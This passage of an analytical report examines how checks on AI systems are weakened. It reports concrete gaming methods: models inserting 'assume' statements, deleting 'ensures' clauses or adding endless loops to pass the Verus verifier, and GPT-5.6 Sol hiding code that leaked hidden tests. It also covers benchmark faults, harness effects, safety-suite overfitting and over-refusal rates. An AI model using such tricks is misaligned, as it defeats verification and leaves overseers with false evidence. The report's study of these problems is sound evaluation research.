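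Hora and Robbes (2026), in *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?*, measured how often agents add mocks. They examined more than 1.2 million commits from 2025 in 2,168 Python, JavaScript and TypeScript repositories. They attributed 48,563 commits to agents because the author or co-author field named one. To find mocks, they searched test files for new names containing words such as "mock", "stub" or "fake". In a manual check, 94 of 100 commits found this way did add mocks.

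Agents added or changed tests in 23% of their commits, compared with 13% of non-agent commits. Among commits that touched tests, 36% of agent commits added mocks, compared with 26% of non-agent commits. The gap was slightly smaller in repositories with more agent activity, at 36% compared with 28%.

Hora and Robbes's comparison of mocks in agent and human commits is weak evidence that agents weaken checks. They count any commit that introduces a mock, whether it adds a new test or changes an old one, and they do not establish which mocks are excessive. A new test with a mock may check something that was previously untested. The kind of work people give agents may also affect the comparison, as may unlabeled agent commits, which count as human. A better measure of harm would be how often a test passes with a mock when the code fails with the real component.

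### Proofs that assume their conclusion

An agent can also get a pass from a program verifier by adding an assumption. Verus, a verifier for Rust programs, offers several ways to add one.

The following function comes, slightly simplified, from Di, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems*. It should return true exactly when every number in a list is below a threshold, as the `ensures` clause (its postcondition) requires:

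```
fn below_threshold(l: &[i32], t: i32) -> (result: bool)
    ensures
        result == forall|i: int| 0 <= i < l.len() ==> l[i] < t,
{
    for i in 0..l.len() {
        if l[i] >= t { return false; }
    }
    assume(forall|i: int| 0 <= i < l.len() ==> l[i] < t);
    true
}
```

At the last line, Verus has to prove that every number is below the threshold. A real proof would add a loop invariant, a condition that holds on every pass through the loop, stating that all the numbers examined so far are below the threshold. The language model instead wrote an `assume` statement containing the same condition that Verus had to prove. Verus accepts an assumed condition without proof, so it had nothing left to prove at that line.

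This function is correct, so the assumption hides no bug. But if the loop started at the second number, the function would ignore the first, and Verus would still accept it.

An unchecked function body has a similar effect. When a programmer marks a function `external_body`, Verus trusts its postcondition without examining the code. If an agent writes an empty function with this mark and the postcondition `false`, everything after a call to it verifies, as with the contradictory postcondition described earlier. Verus still reports the number of verified items and "0 errors", as it would for a real proof.

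Di and colleagues found two further methods while generating training data for a model that writes Verus proofs. The most common was to change the specification. In one example, the model deleted the word `ensures`, which turned the conditions it had to prove into preconditions it could assume. The other method left the check unchanged but inserted an endless loop just before the function returned its result. The postcondition applies only if the function finishes, so a function that never finishes satisfies it. The makers of Verus have since closed this gap by requiring a proof that every loop ends.

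They report that smaller models were especially prone to cheat, and that a model trained on unfiltered proofs would cheat more and more, but they do not give a rate. They observed this in specially trained models, so the finding cannot be applied directly to commercial agents.

Strong models can succeed without weakening the checks. Strelbytska and colleagues tested eleven models on 40 properties of distributed systems, each in two translations. The models could return only the body of a proof, so they could not alter the specification, and a separate check searched accepted proofs for added assumptions. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol Pro each proved all 40 properties in both translations within three attempts. The result does not show what these models would do with a property they could not prove, when the incentive to assume it would be greatest.

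### Weak specifications without cheating

An agent can also write a weak check because writing a good one is hard. In *SWE Atlas*, Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues (2026) asked agents to write tests for code in real projects. They checked whether the tests passed on the working code and failed after the relevant code was replaced with an empty stub. A language model also judged whether the tests covered the cases on a list written by experts.

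Every model's tests detected the empty stub more often than they covered all the required cases, by roughly 10 to 15 percentage points. The leading models mostly missed edge cases. The best agent passed 44% of the test-writing tasks. The stub is an easy fault to catch, and a test that detects a missing function may still overlook a subtle mistake in an implemented one. None of these agents had an existing check to weaken, so the gaps are evidence of limited skill, not tampering.

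Formal specifications have the same problem. Re:Form (2025), a project that trains language models to write specifications for Dafny programs, analysed 115 failures. Sixty were specifications that were too weak, and four were trivial. Those 64 are 56% of the failures, not of all the specifications the project produced. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A Benchmark for Vericoding*, tested whether models can write code that provably meets a given specification. From a small manual sample, they judged that about 9% of the specifications behind successful outputs were too weak. The models did what these tasks required, so the fault lies in the tasks.

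Strelbytska and colleagues translated existing specifications into Verus and found that some of the resulting properties were trivial, meaning that Verus accepted them with an empty proof. These made up 1,235 (9%) of the 13,608 properties that a language model translated and judged provable, and 145 (2%) of the 6,070 results from a conventional translation program. The two methods succeeded on different properties, and some of the originals may already have been trivial, so the difference in rates does not measure how much the language model weakened them.

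Adding an assumption is sometimes legitimate. Some of the original specifications relied on unwritten conditions, and their properties are false without them. Strelbytska and colleagues say that deciding when an added assumption is fair remains an open problem for their system.

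## When a benchmark is corrected, how does the meaning of its score change?

AI benchmarks raise many false alarms, so the organisations that run them have good reason to correct them. A benchmark combines the results of a fixed set of evaluation tasks into one score, which people compare across models and over time. A correction usually makes the score more accurate, but the new score is no longer comparable with earlier ones, and the correction can introduce bias if reviewers look only at failures. Changing the harness or the rule for what counts as a pass can change a score even more than removing faulty tasks.

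### Tests that reject correct code

SWE-bench consists of resolved issues from 12 Python projects. Zhong and colleagues adapted some of them for their impossible tasks. The model receives the text of an issue and the code from before the fix, but not the tests used to grade its change. It passes if its change satisfies the tests written for the original fix and breaks none of the project's other tests. In 2024, engineers working with OpenAI reviewed 1,699 of the tasks, with three engineers reviewing each one. OpenAI published the 500 tasks kept after this review as SWE-bench Verified.

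That review missed many faults. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each task, and another team checked the faults they reported. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks, which is 82 of them:

- In 49 tasks, the tests required details that the issue did not mention. One issue asks a diagram tool to show Python's type hints. Its tests import a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct solution that uses any other name fails before a single test runs.
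- In 26 tasks, the tests covered behaviour that the issue did not ask for. One issue describes a missing solution to a type of equation, but its tests come from a change that fixed three separate issues. Models often fixed the one described and failed on the other two.
- The other seven had miscellaneous faults.

The 59.4% applies only to tasks that a model often failed. The 82 faulty tasks make up 16.4% of the whole benchmark. The audit provides little evidence about the other 362 tasks, particularly about tests so lenient that wrong code passes them, because a pass gave no one a reason to check.

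If all 82 tasks were impossible, the highest achievable score would be 83.6%. The best model had reached 80.9%. But some of these tasks were possible for a model that had seen the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests need a parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue does not explicitly require. The model's reasoning shows that it had learned the parameter from a later release of the software.

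OpenAI then had GPT-5 probe three models from different companies for memorized details, over 15 turns per task. A separate model checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much. Each of the three models could reproduce the original fix or the task's exact wording for at least some tasks. A model that has memorized the fix therefore passes a faulty test of this kind, which a model working only from the issue would fail.

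Removing faulty tasks can change how models rank. Suppose models A and B each pass 400 of the 500 tasks. A passes none of the 82 faulty tasks, while B passes 31 of them from memory. With the 82 removed, A scores 400 out of 418, or 95.7%, and B scores 369 out of 418, or 88.3%. B may also have memorised answers to the remaining tasks, so its new score could still be too high. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, instead of publishing a corrected set.

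### Faults in both directions

The recommendation lasted about five months. The best pass rate on SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken.

An automated filter first compared each task's instructions and tests with models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks. The flagged tasks then went through two reviews. In one, AI agents inspected the code and ran the tests, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 tasks broken. In the other, five engineers examined each task and judged 249 broken. Neither review covered the other 445 tasks, so the estimate leaves out any faults the filter missed.

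Unlike the earlier audit, this one reported faults that raise scores. Some tests cover so little of the requested feature that an incomplete fix passes. The engineers chose this as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark and the agent review in only 4.1%, the largest difference between the two. The review that relied on AI agents therefore found fewer of the faults that make AI models look better than they are, but this may be only because it was more cautious overall.

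Models could also pass without solving the task. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories.

The published figures support the suspicion that some passes were undeserved. The engineers judged about 25% of the tasks to be broken mainly for reasons other than lenient tests, such as missing requirements or overly strict tests. A model that failed all of these tasks but passed the rest would score about 75%. The best pass rate was 80.3%, so at least one model passed some of these tasks, perhaps by guessing the unstated requirement, remembering the fix or copying it. Repairing only the strict tests would raise scores and leave the lenient tests in place.

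### Correcting the answers

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems, and a model gets a point for each correct answer. A problem or its recorded answer can be wrong. In May 2026, Epoch AI, the research organisation that runs the benchmark, announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch said it believed most of the flags were valid, though people had not yet checked them. If a fatal error means that the right answer is marked wrong, a perfect mathematician would have scored only about two-thirds.

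Epoch released the corrected set a month later. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350. In Tier 4, the hardest part, it corrected 12 problems and removed 7, leaving 43 of the original 50.

If a benchmark lists a wrong answer to a problem, it fails models that answer correctly and passes any model that makes the same mistake as the problem's author. The first error is likely to be far more common, because there are many wrong answers a mistaken model could give. Consistent with this, Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which reposts Epoch's announcements, reports that scores rose across the board and rankings stayed broadly similar.

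A model's new score cannot be calculated from its old score alone. Suppose a model solved 10 of the original 50 Tier 4 problems, scoring 20%, and Epoch left all 10 unchanged. On the corrected set, it would score 23% if it solved none of the 12 corrected problems and 51% if it solved all of them. If Epoch removed some of the 10 problems it had solved, it could score lower than before. Epoch therefore published new scores for some earlier models, which allows them to be compared fairly with newer ones. Epoch also discloses that OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it, which matters to anyone comparing OpenAI's scores with those of other companies.

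### Reviewing only the flagged cases

Safety evaluations often report the share of a model's transcripts (records of what it wrote and did) in which it broke a rule. An automated grader flags violations, and people may then review the flags to remove false alarms.

In a hypothetical example, a grader flags 40 of 1,000 transcripts. Reviewers find that 25 of the flags are false alarms and 15 are correct. The grader also missed 20 violations in the 960 unflagged transcripts, which nobody reviews.

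| Method of counting | Violations | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| All real violations | 35 | 3.5% |
| The grader's flags | 40 | 4.0% |
| Flags that reviewers confirmed | 15 | 1.5% |

The reviewers were right about every transcript they read, yet their violation rate is further from the true rate than the grader's. The grader's 25 false alarms had nearly cancelled out its 20 missed violations, and the review removed all the false alarms without correcting any of the missed violations.

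Let F be the number of false alarms and M the number of missed violations. Before the review, the count is off by F − M. Afterwards, it is too low by M. The review therefore brings the count closer to the truth only if F is more than twice M. In the example, F is 25 and twice M is 40, so the review makes the count less accurate. Reviewers who read only the flagged transcripts learn F but not M, so they cannot tell whether their review has improved the count.

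The bias is worse when only one of two results has been reviewed. If a developer publishes the grader's 4.0% for one model and a reviewed 1.5% for its successor, the rate appears to have fallen by more than half, even if the two models behave identically. Reviewers could estimate M by reading a random sample of the unflagged transcripts, but the sample has to be fairly large. A sample of 96 from the 960 would contain two of the missed violations on average, and about one in eight such samples would contain none.

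An audit of failed benchmark tasks has the same bias. It can raise a capability score but not lower it, just as a review of flagged violations can only lower the violation rate. The developer would welcome either change.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* and, several models later, its *Gemini 3.8 Flash* both say that the company keeps refining its automated safety evaluations to reduce false positives and false negatives, so the results are not directly comparable with those in earlier model cards. Staff also review flagged content, and they confirmed that losses were "overwhelmingly either a) false positives or b) not egregious".

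The warning about comparisons is useful, and the company says it works on both kinds of error. But reading flagged content cannot reveal the violations that a grader missed. The quoted phrase also combines the grader's mistakes with real but milder violations, so a reader who sees a worse result for a new model cannot tell how much comes from each. The cards do appear to use the review to explain the automated results, not to correct the rate, so any bias affects how people interpret the figures more than the figures themselves.

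### The same model in two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of turn-based puzzle games that come without instructions. The score compares the number of actions a model needs with the number that people needed. In July 2026, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* argued that GPT-5.6 Sol had done badly largely because of the harness.

The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again at each move from only its past moves and some brief notes. The harness also dropped the oldest messages when the record grew beyond 175,000 characters. OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the cut-off with compaction, which summarises earlier material instead of deleting it. On the public games, the model's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much output.

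ARC Prize, the foundation behind the benchmark, now reports results from two harnesses. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes that a model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's reasoning and uses compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores, from September 2026, on games that are not public:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
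|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The harness also determines how much the other settings matter. Changing the reasoning effort moves the score by up to 45 points in the Standard harness but by only about three in the Provider Adapter harness, where scores are already almost at the maximum.

Whether the new harness is a correction depends on what the benchmark is supposed to measure. OpenAI wants tests to match how people use its models, and its products keep the model's reasoning. By that standard, the old harness raised false alarms, because the model failed for lack of a memory it has in normal use. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models from different companies through the same minimal interface, and believes that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games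 under those conditions. For that purpose, a model's inability to keep adequate notes is a real failure. Both harnesses use the same games and scoring, so each score fairly measures what its harness is meant to test.

Comparing scores from different harnesses is misleading. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how a comparison of 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol spread widely, including in The Next Web's own coverage. The 99.9% came from the Provider Adapter harness and the 7.8% from the Standard one. In the Standard harness, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement over 7.8%. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* now explains both harnesses in its notes.

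The effect is smaller on other benchmarks but can still affect how large a lead appears. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 includes results on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 65.4% in a harness called Terminus-2. Anthropic measured GPT-5.2-Codex at 57.5% in the same harness and at 64.7% in OpenAI's own. Claude's lead is therefore 7.9 points when both models use Terminus-2, but 0.7 points when GPT-5.2-Codex uses OpenAI's harness. Anthropic's summary table lists the 64.7% score.

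Sometimes the harness and the grading change together. CORE-Bench tests whether an agent can reproduce the results of published research. The leaderboard *CORE-Bench Hard* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 did much better with a harness based on Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, than with the standard one, especially after people corrected a few grading errors by hand. Its maintainers then declared the benchmark solved. The grading corrections removed false alarms, while the gain from the new harness showed that the model could do more with better software around it.

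Decisions like this matter because evaluators often retire a benchmark once accuracy reaches its limit and replace it with a harder version (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026, *Life After Benchmark Saturation*). A correction can therefore lead evaluators to stop using a benchmark.

### Three ways to count cheating

The rule for counting a pass can matter even more. METR, which evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time. Task length is the time a skilled person needs. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon but detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested in the same harness.

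METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the evaluation or uses a method that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The result depends on what METR does with such runs:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
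|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the run | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | not given |

METR's standard method counts cheating as failure. A model that steals an answer has not solved the task, so counting the run as a success would narrow the check. But a model that cheated might have been able to solve the task honestly, in which case 11.3 hours underestimates its ability. Any cheating that METR failed to notice counts as success, which raises the estimate.

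Discarding the runs removed all the data for several long tasks that would have been informative, which is why the interval is so wide. The remaining runs are not a random selection, since the model may cheat more on tasks it finds hard. METR also believes that prompts and exact task wording can affect how often a model cheats, so different wording could produce a different time horizon for the same model.

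METR does not consider any of the three values a robust measurement. It used other evidence, benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities, to conclude that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, but METR says it did not change its conclusions or tone as a result.

### Models that debug their own evaluations

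Developers increasingly use AI models to find out whether a failed run is the fault of the model being tested or the harness. Anthropic reports in the Claude Opus 4.6 system card that it used the model extensively, through Claude Code, to debug the model's own evaluation infrastructure, analyse the results and fix problems under time pressure. Anthropic acknowledges that a misaligned model, one with goals its developers did not intend, could use such access to influence the measurement of its own capabilities. It also warns that teams "may accept code changes they don't fully understand".

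The company does not believe this was a significant risk with Claude Opus 4.6, because it considers its current training methods unlikely to produce a model with dangerous, coherent goals of its own, and because it found no evidence of such goals in this model. If it looked for that evidence partly with evaluations the model had helped repair, the second reason is weaker than it would be if only people or a different model had worked on them.

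A model can distort its own score without having bad goals. Suppose an engineer with a deadline asks it to investigate 50 of its own failed runs, and it finds that 10 of them ran out of time because the harness was slow. It raises the time limit, and those 10 runs now pass. Each repair may be correct, but nobody has asked the model to look for undeserved passes, such as runs in which the grader accepted an incomplete answer. The score can then only rise, as it does when human reviewers examine only failures. The model might also repair the harness by changing whatever prevents a pass, as some coding agents did with failing tests in the experiments by Zhong and colleagues.

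## Do safety test suites become fitted to the failures already known?

A safety score can become misleading even if nobody changes the check. A safety test suite is usually a fixed list of prompts, many of which the model should refuse, and developers often see the results while still working on the model. If they keep adjusting the model until it passes, it may improve more on the listed prompts than on the prompts that users will send. This is similar to special-casing by a coding agent, because a pass becomes weaker evidence about other inputs. It is not weakening in the sense used here, because each prompt still passes or fails by the same rule.

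It can happen in three ways:

- Developers train the model on the test prompts or on close copies of them.
- They repair each failure that somebody reports and add it to the suite, which gradually fills with failures they have already repaired.
- They build many versions of the model and release the one that scores best on the suite.

Each of these can raise a score without making the model safer. It is harder to tell how much of a particular score comes from fitting, because new prompts usually differ from old ones in other ways too.

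### Test prompts in the training data

Public test suites and public training data can come from the same collections. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) presents a guardrail, a classifier that blocks harmful requests to an AI system. Its developers filtered the training data for overlap with the test prompts while assembling it, and checked again after training. They still found overlap for 21.3% of the prompts in the Aegis-2.0 test set and 10.0% of the attack prompts in the S-Eval test set. They had used the repository behind Aegis-2.0 as a source of training data.

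*Baszta* (2026), which presents a Polish safety classifier, had a similar problem. It compared six public benchmarks with the classifier's training data and then reported results on only four. The comparison looked for exact matches, ignoring capitals and spacing, so it would have missed a reworded copy of a test prompt.

Overlap with training data does not always inflate a score. *Beyond Solver Verdicts* (2026) gives an example from outside AI safety, a model that judges translations of problems into formal language. In its test set, 31.4% of the 950 rows repeated a problem statement from the training data. The model scored 0.961 on all the rows and 0.955 on those with new statements, so the repeats made little difference. *StepGuard* (2026) reports that a guardrail's performance did not fall systematically when its developers retrained it without examples involving tools very similar to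 those in the benchmarks. However, an unchanged score doesn't rule out other leaks, as the alarm filters with leaking features showed.

### Choosing the best of many versions

Choosing the version with the highest test score can inflate that score even if no test prompt enters the training data. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) explains how this happens when researchers try several sets of instructions on the same model. The model never changes, but the instructions with the highest score tend to be ones that happened to suit the test items.

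Suppose a suite has 200 prompts, and a developer has 20 versions of a model that would each handle 90% of all such prompts correctly. Each version's score varies by chance, with a standard deviation of

√(0.9 × 0.1 / 200) ≈ 2.1 percentage points.

If the versions make independent errors, the best of the 20 scores is on average about 1.87 standard deviations, or about 4 points, above the true rate. The developer can therefore expect the best version to score about 94%. Its reported failure rate would be about 6% instead of 10%, although it is no safer than the other 19. With 200 versions, the expected best score rises to about 95%. With 20 versions and 2,000 prompts, the expected best score is only about 91%.

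The real effect is smaller because every version is tested on the same prompts, and versions of one model tend to fail on the same hard ones. If they all failed on exactly the same prompts, their scores would be identical, and there would be no lucky version to choose. If any two versions' results on a prompt have a correlation of ρ, the 4 points are multiplied by √(1 − ρ). With a correlation of 0.75, the expected best score is about 92%. All the versions' scores can still be too high, for instance if the 200 prompts happen to be easy, but choosing among the versions does not cause that error.

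The versions may also differ in quality, in which case part of the winner's lead is real. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives the expected overstatement as

(1 − h²) × σ × κ,

where σ is the standard deviation of the measured scores, κ is the 1.87 from above (for 20 candidates), and h² is the share of the variance that comes from real differences. If that share is half, then half of the winner's lead over the average is luck. The formula assumes a fresh suite, on which luck that all the candidates share averages out to zero.

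A developer who accepts every change that improves the score can also accept changes that make the model worse. Suppose a change makes the model 1 point worse, and the suite measures its effect with a random error whose standard deviation is also 1 point. The change will look like an improvement about one time in six, and in those cases the measured gain will average about half a point.

Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated the selection effect on public leaderboards. They repeatedly drew random samples of a benchmark's tasks and re-ranked the models on each sample. They used each model's actual results on the sampled tasks, so the method accounts for the models' tendency to fail on the same tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, two of 173 entries tied for first place at 79.2%, and they estimated that this score was 0.9 points too high. The top score rose 13 times during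 2025, and seven of those rises were smaller than 0.9 points.

Xu and colleagues could not clearly distinguish the top 13 entries from one another. If those 13 were equally good and made independent errors, the calculation above would predict an overstatement of about 3 points. The lower estimate makes sense if models often fail on the same tasks, though the 13 probably also differ somewhat in quality. Across 14 benchmarks, the estimates ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points. None of these benchmarks is a safety suite. Leaderboards also contain only published entries, while a developer may test many versions privately.

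The winner's score and the performance users will get are therefore different quantities. In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) estimate the performance users will get by scoring the chosen version on items that were not used to choose it. In their experiments on a general knowledge test, relying on the winner's score could change the conclusion about whether tuning had helped at all. The makers of the Polish classifier acknowledge this kind of bias, because they selected their final model on the same 520-prompt suite that produced its main result.

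### Ten guardrails on public and new prompts

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten guardrails on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 new ones written for the study. Qwen3Guard-8B, the best performer overall, handled 91.0% of the public prompts correctly but only 33.8% of the new ones. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B's accuracy fell by 6.5 points. Young suggests that the large drops may come from overfitting to public benchmarks or from test prompts in the training data, but acknowledges that the study cannot prove this.

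Part of the difference comes from the mix of prompts. About 500 of the public prompts were harmless, compared with 10 of the new ones. A guardrail that allows nearly everything will therefore score much higher on the public set, even if it misses the same share of harmful prompts in both. The last two columns below cover only the harmful prompts. Their figures are derived from the study's published percentages, and they are ranges because the study does not include each guardrail's results on the 10 new harmless prompts.

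| Guardrail | All public prompts | All new prompts | Harmful public prompts | Harmful new prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 82–83% | 43–50% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |

LlamaGuard-3-8B appears to lose 26 points on the new prompts, but it caught about a fifth of the harmful prompts in both sets. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B caught about half in both, but it also mishandled a third of the harmless prompts, so its small loss doesn't show that it classifies prompts well. The mix of harmful and harmless prompts explains almost none of Qwen3Guard's drop. Chance can't explain the drop either, since Young gives a margin of error of about 8 points for the new prompts.

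But the new prompts were also written in a different style. Most of the public benchmark's requests state a harmful aim openly, while the new prompts place theirs in a professional or personal context that makes them look legitimate. Such prompts could be harder even for a guardrail that had never seen the public ones. *Intent Laundering* (2026) finds that two other public safety datasets contain far more openly alarming words than real attacks do. A guardrail could learn to recognise such words and score well on these datasets without memorising any prompts.

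Some of the new prompts are also doubtful tests. Young counts it as an error when a guardrail allows certain borderline questions, including one about which household chemicals should never be mixed. The guardrails were also supposed to block a request for a late refund after a death in the family. Some of the failures on the new prompts may therefore be false alarms raised by the test.

A better test of overfitting would use new prompts in the same style as the public ones. If Qwen3Guard still caught about 90% of them, the drop would be due to the different style. If it caught far fewer, overfitting would be the more likely explanation.

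### Fresh prompts for chat models

Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil (2026), in *SSP-Bench*, compared fixed and freshly generated tests for the chat models themselves. For the fresh safety test, a language model wrote harmful requests based on records of real AI incidents. The researchers then chose prompts that many models failed, especially those on which models disagreed. They used one group of models to choose the prompts and another for the final comparison.

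| Model | Safe responses, fixed tests | Safe responses, fresh test |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 97.3% | 68.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 93.1% | 55.5% |
| GPT-5 | 95.6% | 96.9% |
| Claude 3.5 | 99.3% | 99.3% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 85.6% | 99.1% |

The researchers selected the fresh prompts partly for difficulty, so the lower scores alone do not show overfitting. The ranking of the models is more informative, because harder prompts alone need not change it. Deniz and colleagues measured agreement between the old and new rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. It was −0.016, so the old ranking did not predict the new one.

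Most of that disagreement came from how the fixed score combined different kinds of test. Seven of its nine tests measured whether a model refuses harmful requests, and the other two measured whether its output contains harmful language. A model that refuses often can do well on the first seven and badly on the other two. When Deniz and colleagues used only the seven refusal tests, τ rose to 0.670, so the old refusal tests still predicted fairly well how models would rank on new prompts. This is evidence against the view that fixed suites measure only memorised answers, but some models may still have gained more from fitting than others.

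### Missed harm and false alarms

A guardrail raises a false alarm when it blocks a harmless request, and it can avoid nearly all false alarms by blocking almost nothing. In Young's study, LlamaGuard-3-8B accepted 97% of the harmless prompts but caught only 21.8% of the harmful ones. A community version of an older LlamaGuard accepted 99% of the harmless prompts and caught only 4.5% of the harmful ones. The smaller LlamaGuard-3-1B caught more of the harmful prompts, 58%, but accepted 64% of the harmless ones.

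Suppose a service receives 1,000 requests, of which 10 are harmful, and the rates from Young's study apply. The community version of LlamaGuard would raise about six false alarms and probably miss all or nearly all of the harmful requests. Qwen3Guard would catch about eight of the 10 but raise about 87 false alarms. An operator who hears mainly from users annoyed by false alarms could easily prefer LlamaGuard.

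Chat models can make the opposite mistake by refusing too much. On the fresh tests by Deniz and colleagues, Claude 3.5 responded safely to 99.3% of harmful prompts but answered only 67.8% of harmless prompts that resembled harmful ones. Gemini 3 answered all of the harmless prompts but responded safely to only 55.5% of the harmful ones. Claude 4.5 did well on both, with 93.2% and 96.8%, so better models can reduce both kinds of error.

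For a single classifier, however, a stricter threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other, and the test suite can determine which error the developers notice. The 520-prompt suite for the Polish classifier contained no safe text, and 505 of its prompts were in the "crime" category. *Baszta* compares two settings of the same model. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the five harm categories.

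| Data used to set the thresholds | Macro F1 on the harmful prompts | Safe text flagged |
|---|---|---|
| The 520-prompt suite | 0.700 | 100% |
| A set with safe and harmful text | 0.496 | 5.5% |

With the thresholds that scored best on the suite, the classifier labelled every safe text as crime. The suite contained no safe texts, so these errors could not lower the classifier's score.

### Repairing one failure at a time

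A model's score can rise just because developers add repaired failures to the test suite. Suppose a model passes 180 of 200 prompts, and testers then report 50 new failures. The developers repair exactly those 50 and add them to the suite. The model now passes 230 of 250 prompts, so its score has risen from 90% to 92%, even if its behaviour is unchanged on every other prompt.

Adding many rewordings of each failure makes the suite larger but not much broader. In *RACC*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out that safety testing mostly relies on fixed datasets, with no systematic measure of how much they cover. They propose a coverage measure based on the model's internal states, designed so that near-duplicates do not increase it.

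A repair can also do damage that the repaired prompt does not reveal. Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026), in *PatchBench*, collected 400 confirmed failures, 50 from each of eight open models. For each failure, they generated 29 related prompts:

- Nineteen keep the harmful aim but change the wording, spelling or language.
- Five are harmless requests with the same structure.
- Five are harmless and reuse the key harmful words.

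They then tested four repair methods on four of the models. The methods use activation steering, which changes a model's internal signals while it runs, without retraining. The table gives results for two of these four models. The harmful prompts include the original failure.

| Repair method | Llama 3.1 8B: harmful refused | Llama 3.1 8B: harmless not refused | Gemma 3 4B: harmful refused | Gemma 3 4B: harmless not refused |
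|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2% | 97.1% | 18.2% | 98.8% |
| AlphaSteer | 87.7% | 73.8% | 65.8% | 94.8% |
| AdaSteer | 88.5% | 65.3% | 87.6% | 86.7% |
| AST | 88.4% | 47.8% | 87.1% | 28.4% |
| CAST | 81.5% | 70.8% | 58.5% | 76.8% |

Gemma refused almost the same share of harmful prompts with AdaSteer as with AST. But with AST it also refused more than 70% of the harmless ones, compared with about 13% with AdaSteer. The two repairs would score about the same on a suite made up only of old failures and their variants.

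A general test of ability can miss the damage too. With CAST, Llama's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by only 0.07 points, while the share of harmless neighbours it did not refuse fell by 26 points. MMLU scores did sometimes drop sharply, however, and AST cut Gemma's by 17 points.

Each group was built around a request that the model had answered, but before any repair the two models refused 18% and 31% of the harmful prompts in these groups. A small change in wording can therefore turn a failure into a pass, so a pass on the original prompt alone is weak evidence that a repair worked. The experiment tested only steering, and retraining a model on reported failures may have different side effects.

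### What a regression suite can show

Software developers keep a collection of tests for old bugs, called a regression suite, because later changes often bring those bugs back. A list of repaired safety failures serves the same purpose. If a new version of a model fails a prompt that the previous version passed, the developers know that something has become worse and where to start looking. Fitting the suite to known failures does not undermine this use, because the aim is only to check whether those failures have returned.

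Testing even this narrow claim may require repeated runs, since a model can respond differently to the same prompt. If an old failure now occurs in one attempt out of ten, a single run will miss it 90% of the time, and ten independent runs will all miss it about 35% of the time.

Versions are also difficult to compare over time if the whole suite changes at every release, so *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) suggests combining a stable set of items with new ones that developers have not seen. However, it notes that keeping items private makes them harder for outsiders to audit.

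Developers cannot use a regression suite to estimate how often the model fails in use. If the model correctly handled 200 prompts drawn at random from what users send, its true failure rate would be below about 1.5% with 95% confidence. This calculation does not apply to 200 repaired failures, because developers added each prompt after someone found that the model failed on it, then worked on the model until it passed.

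## How can a weakened check be detected?

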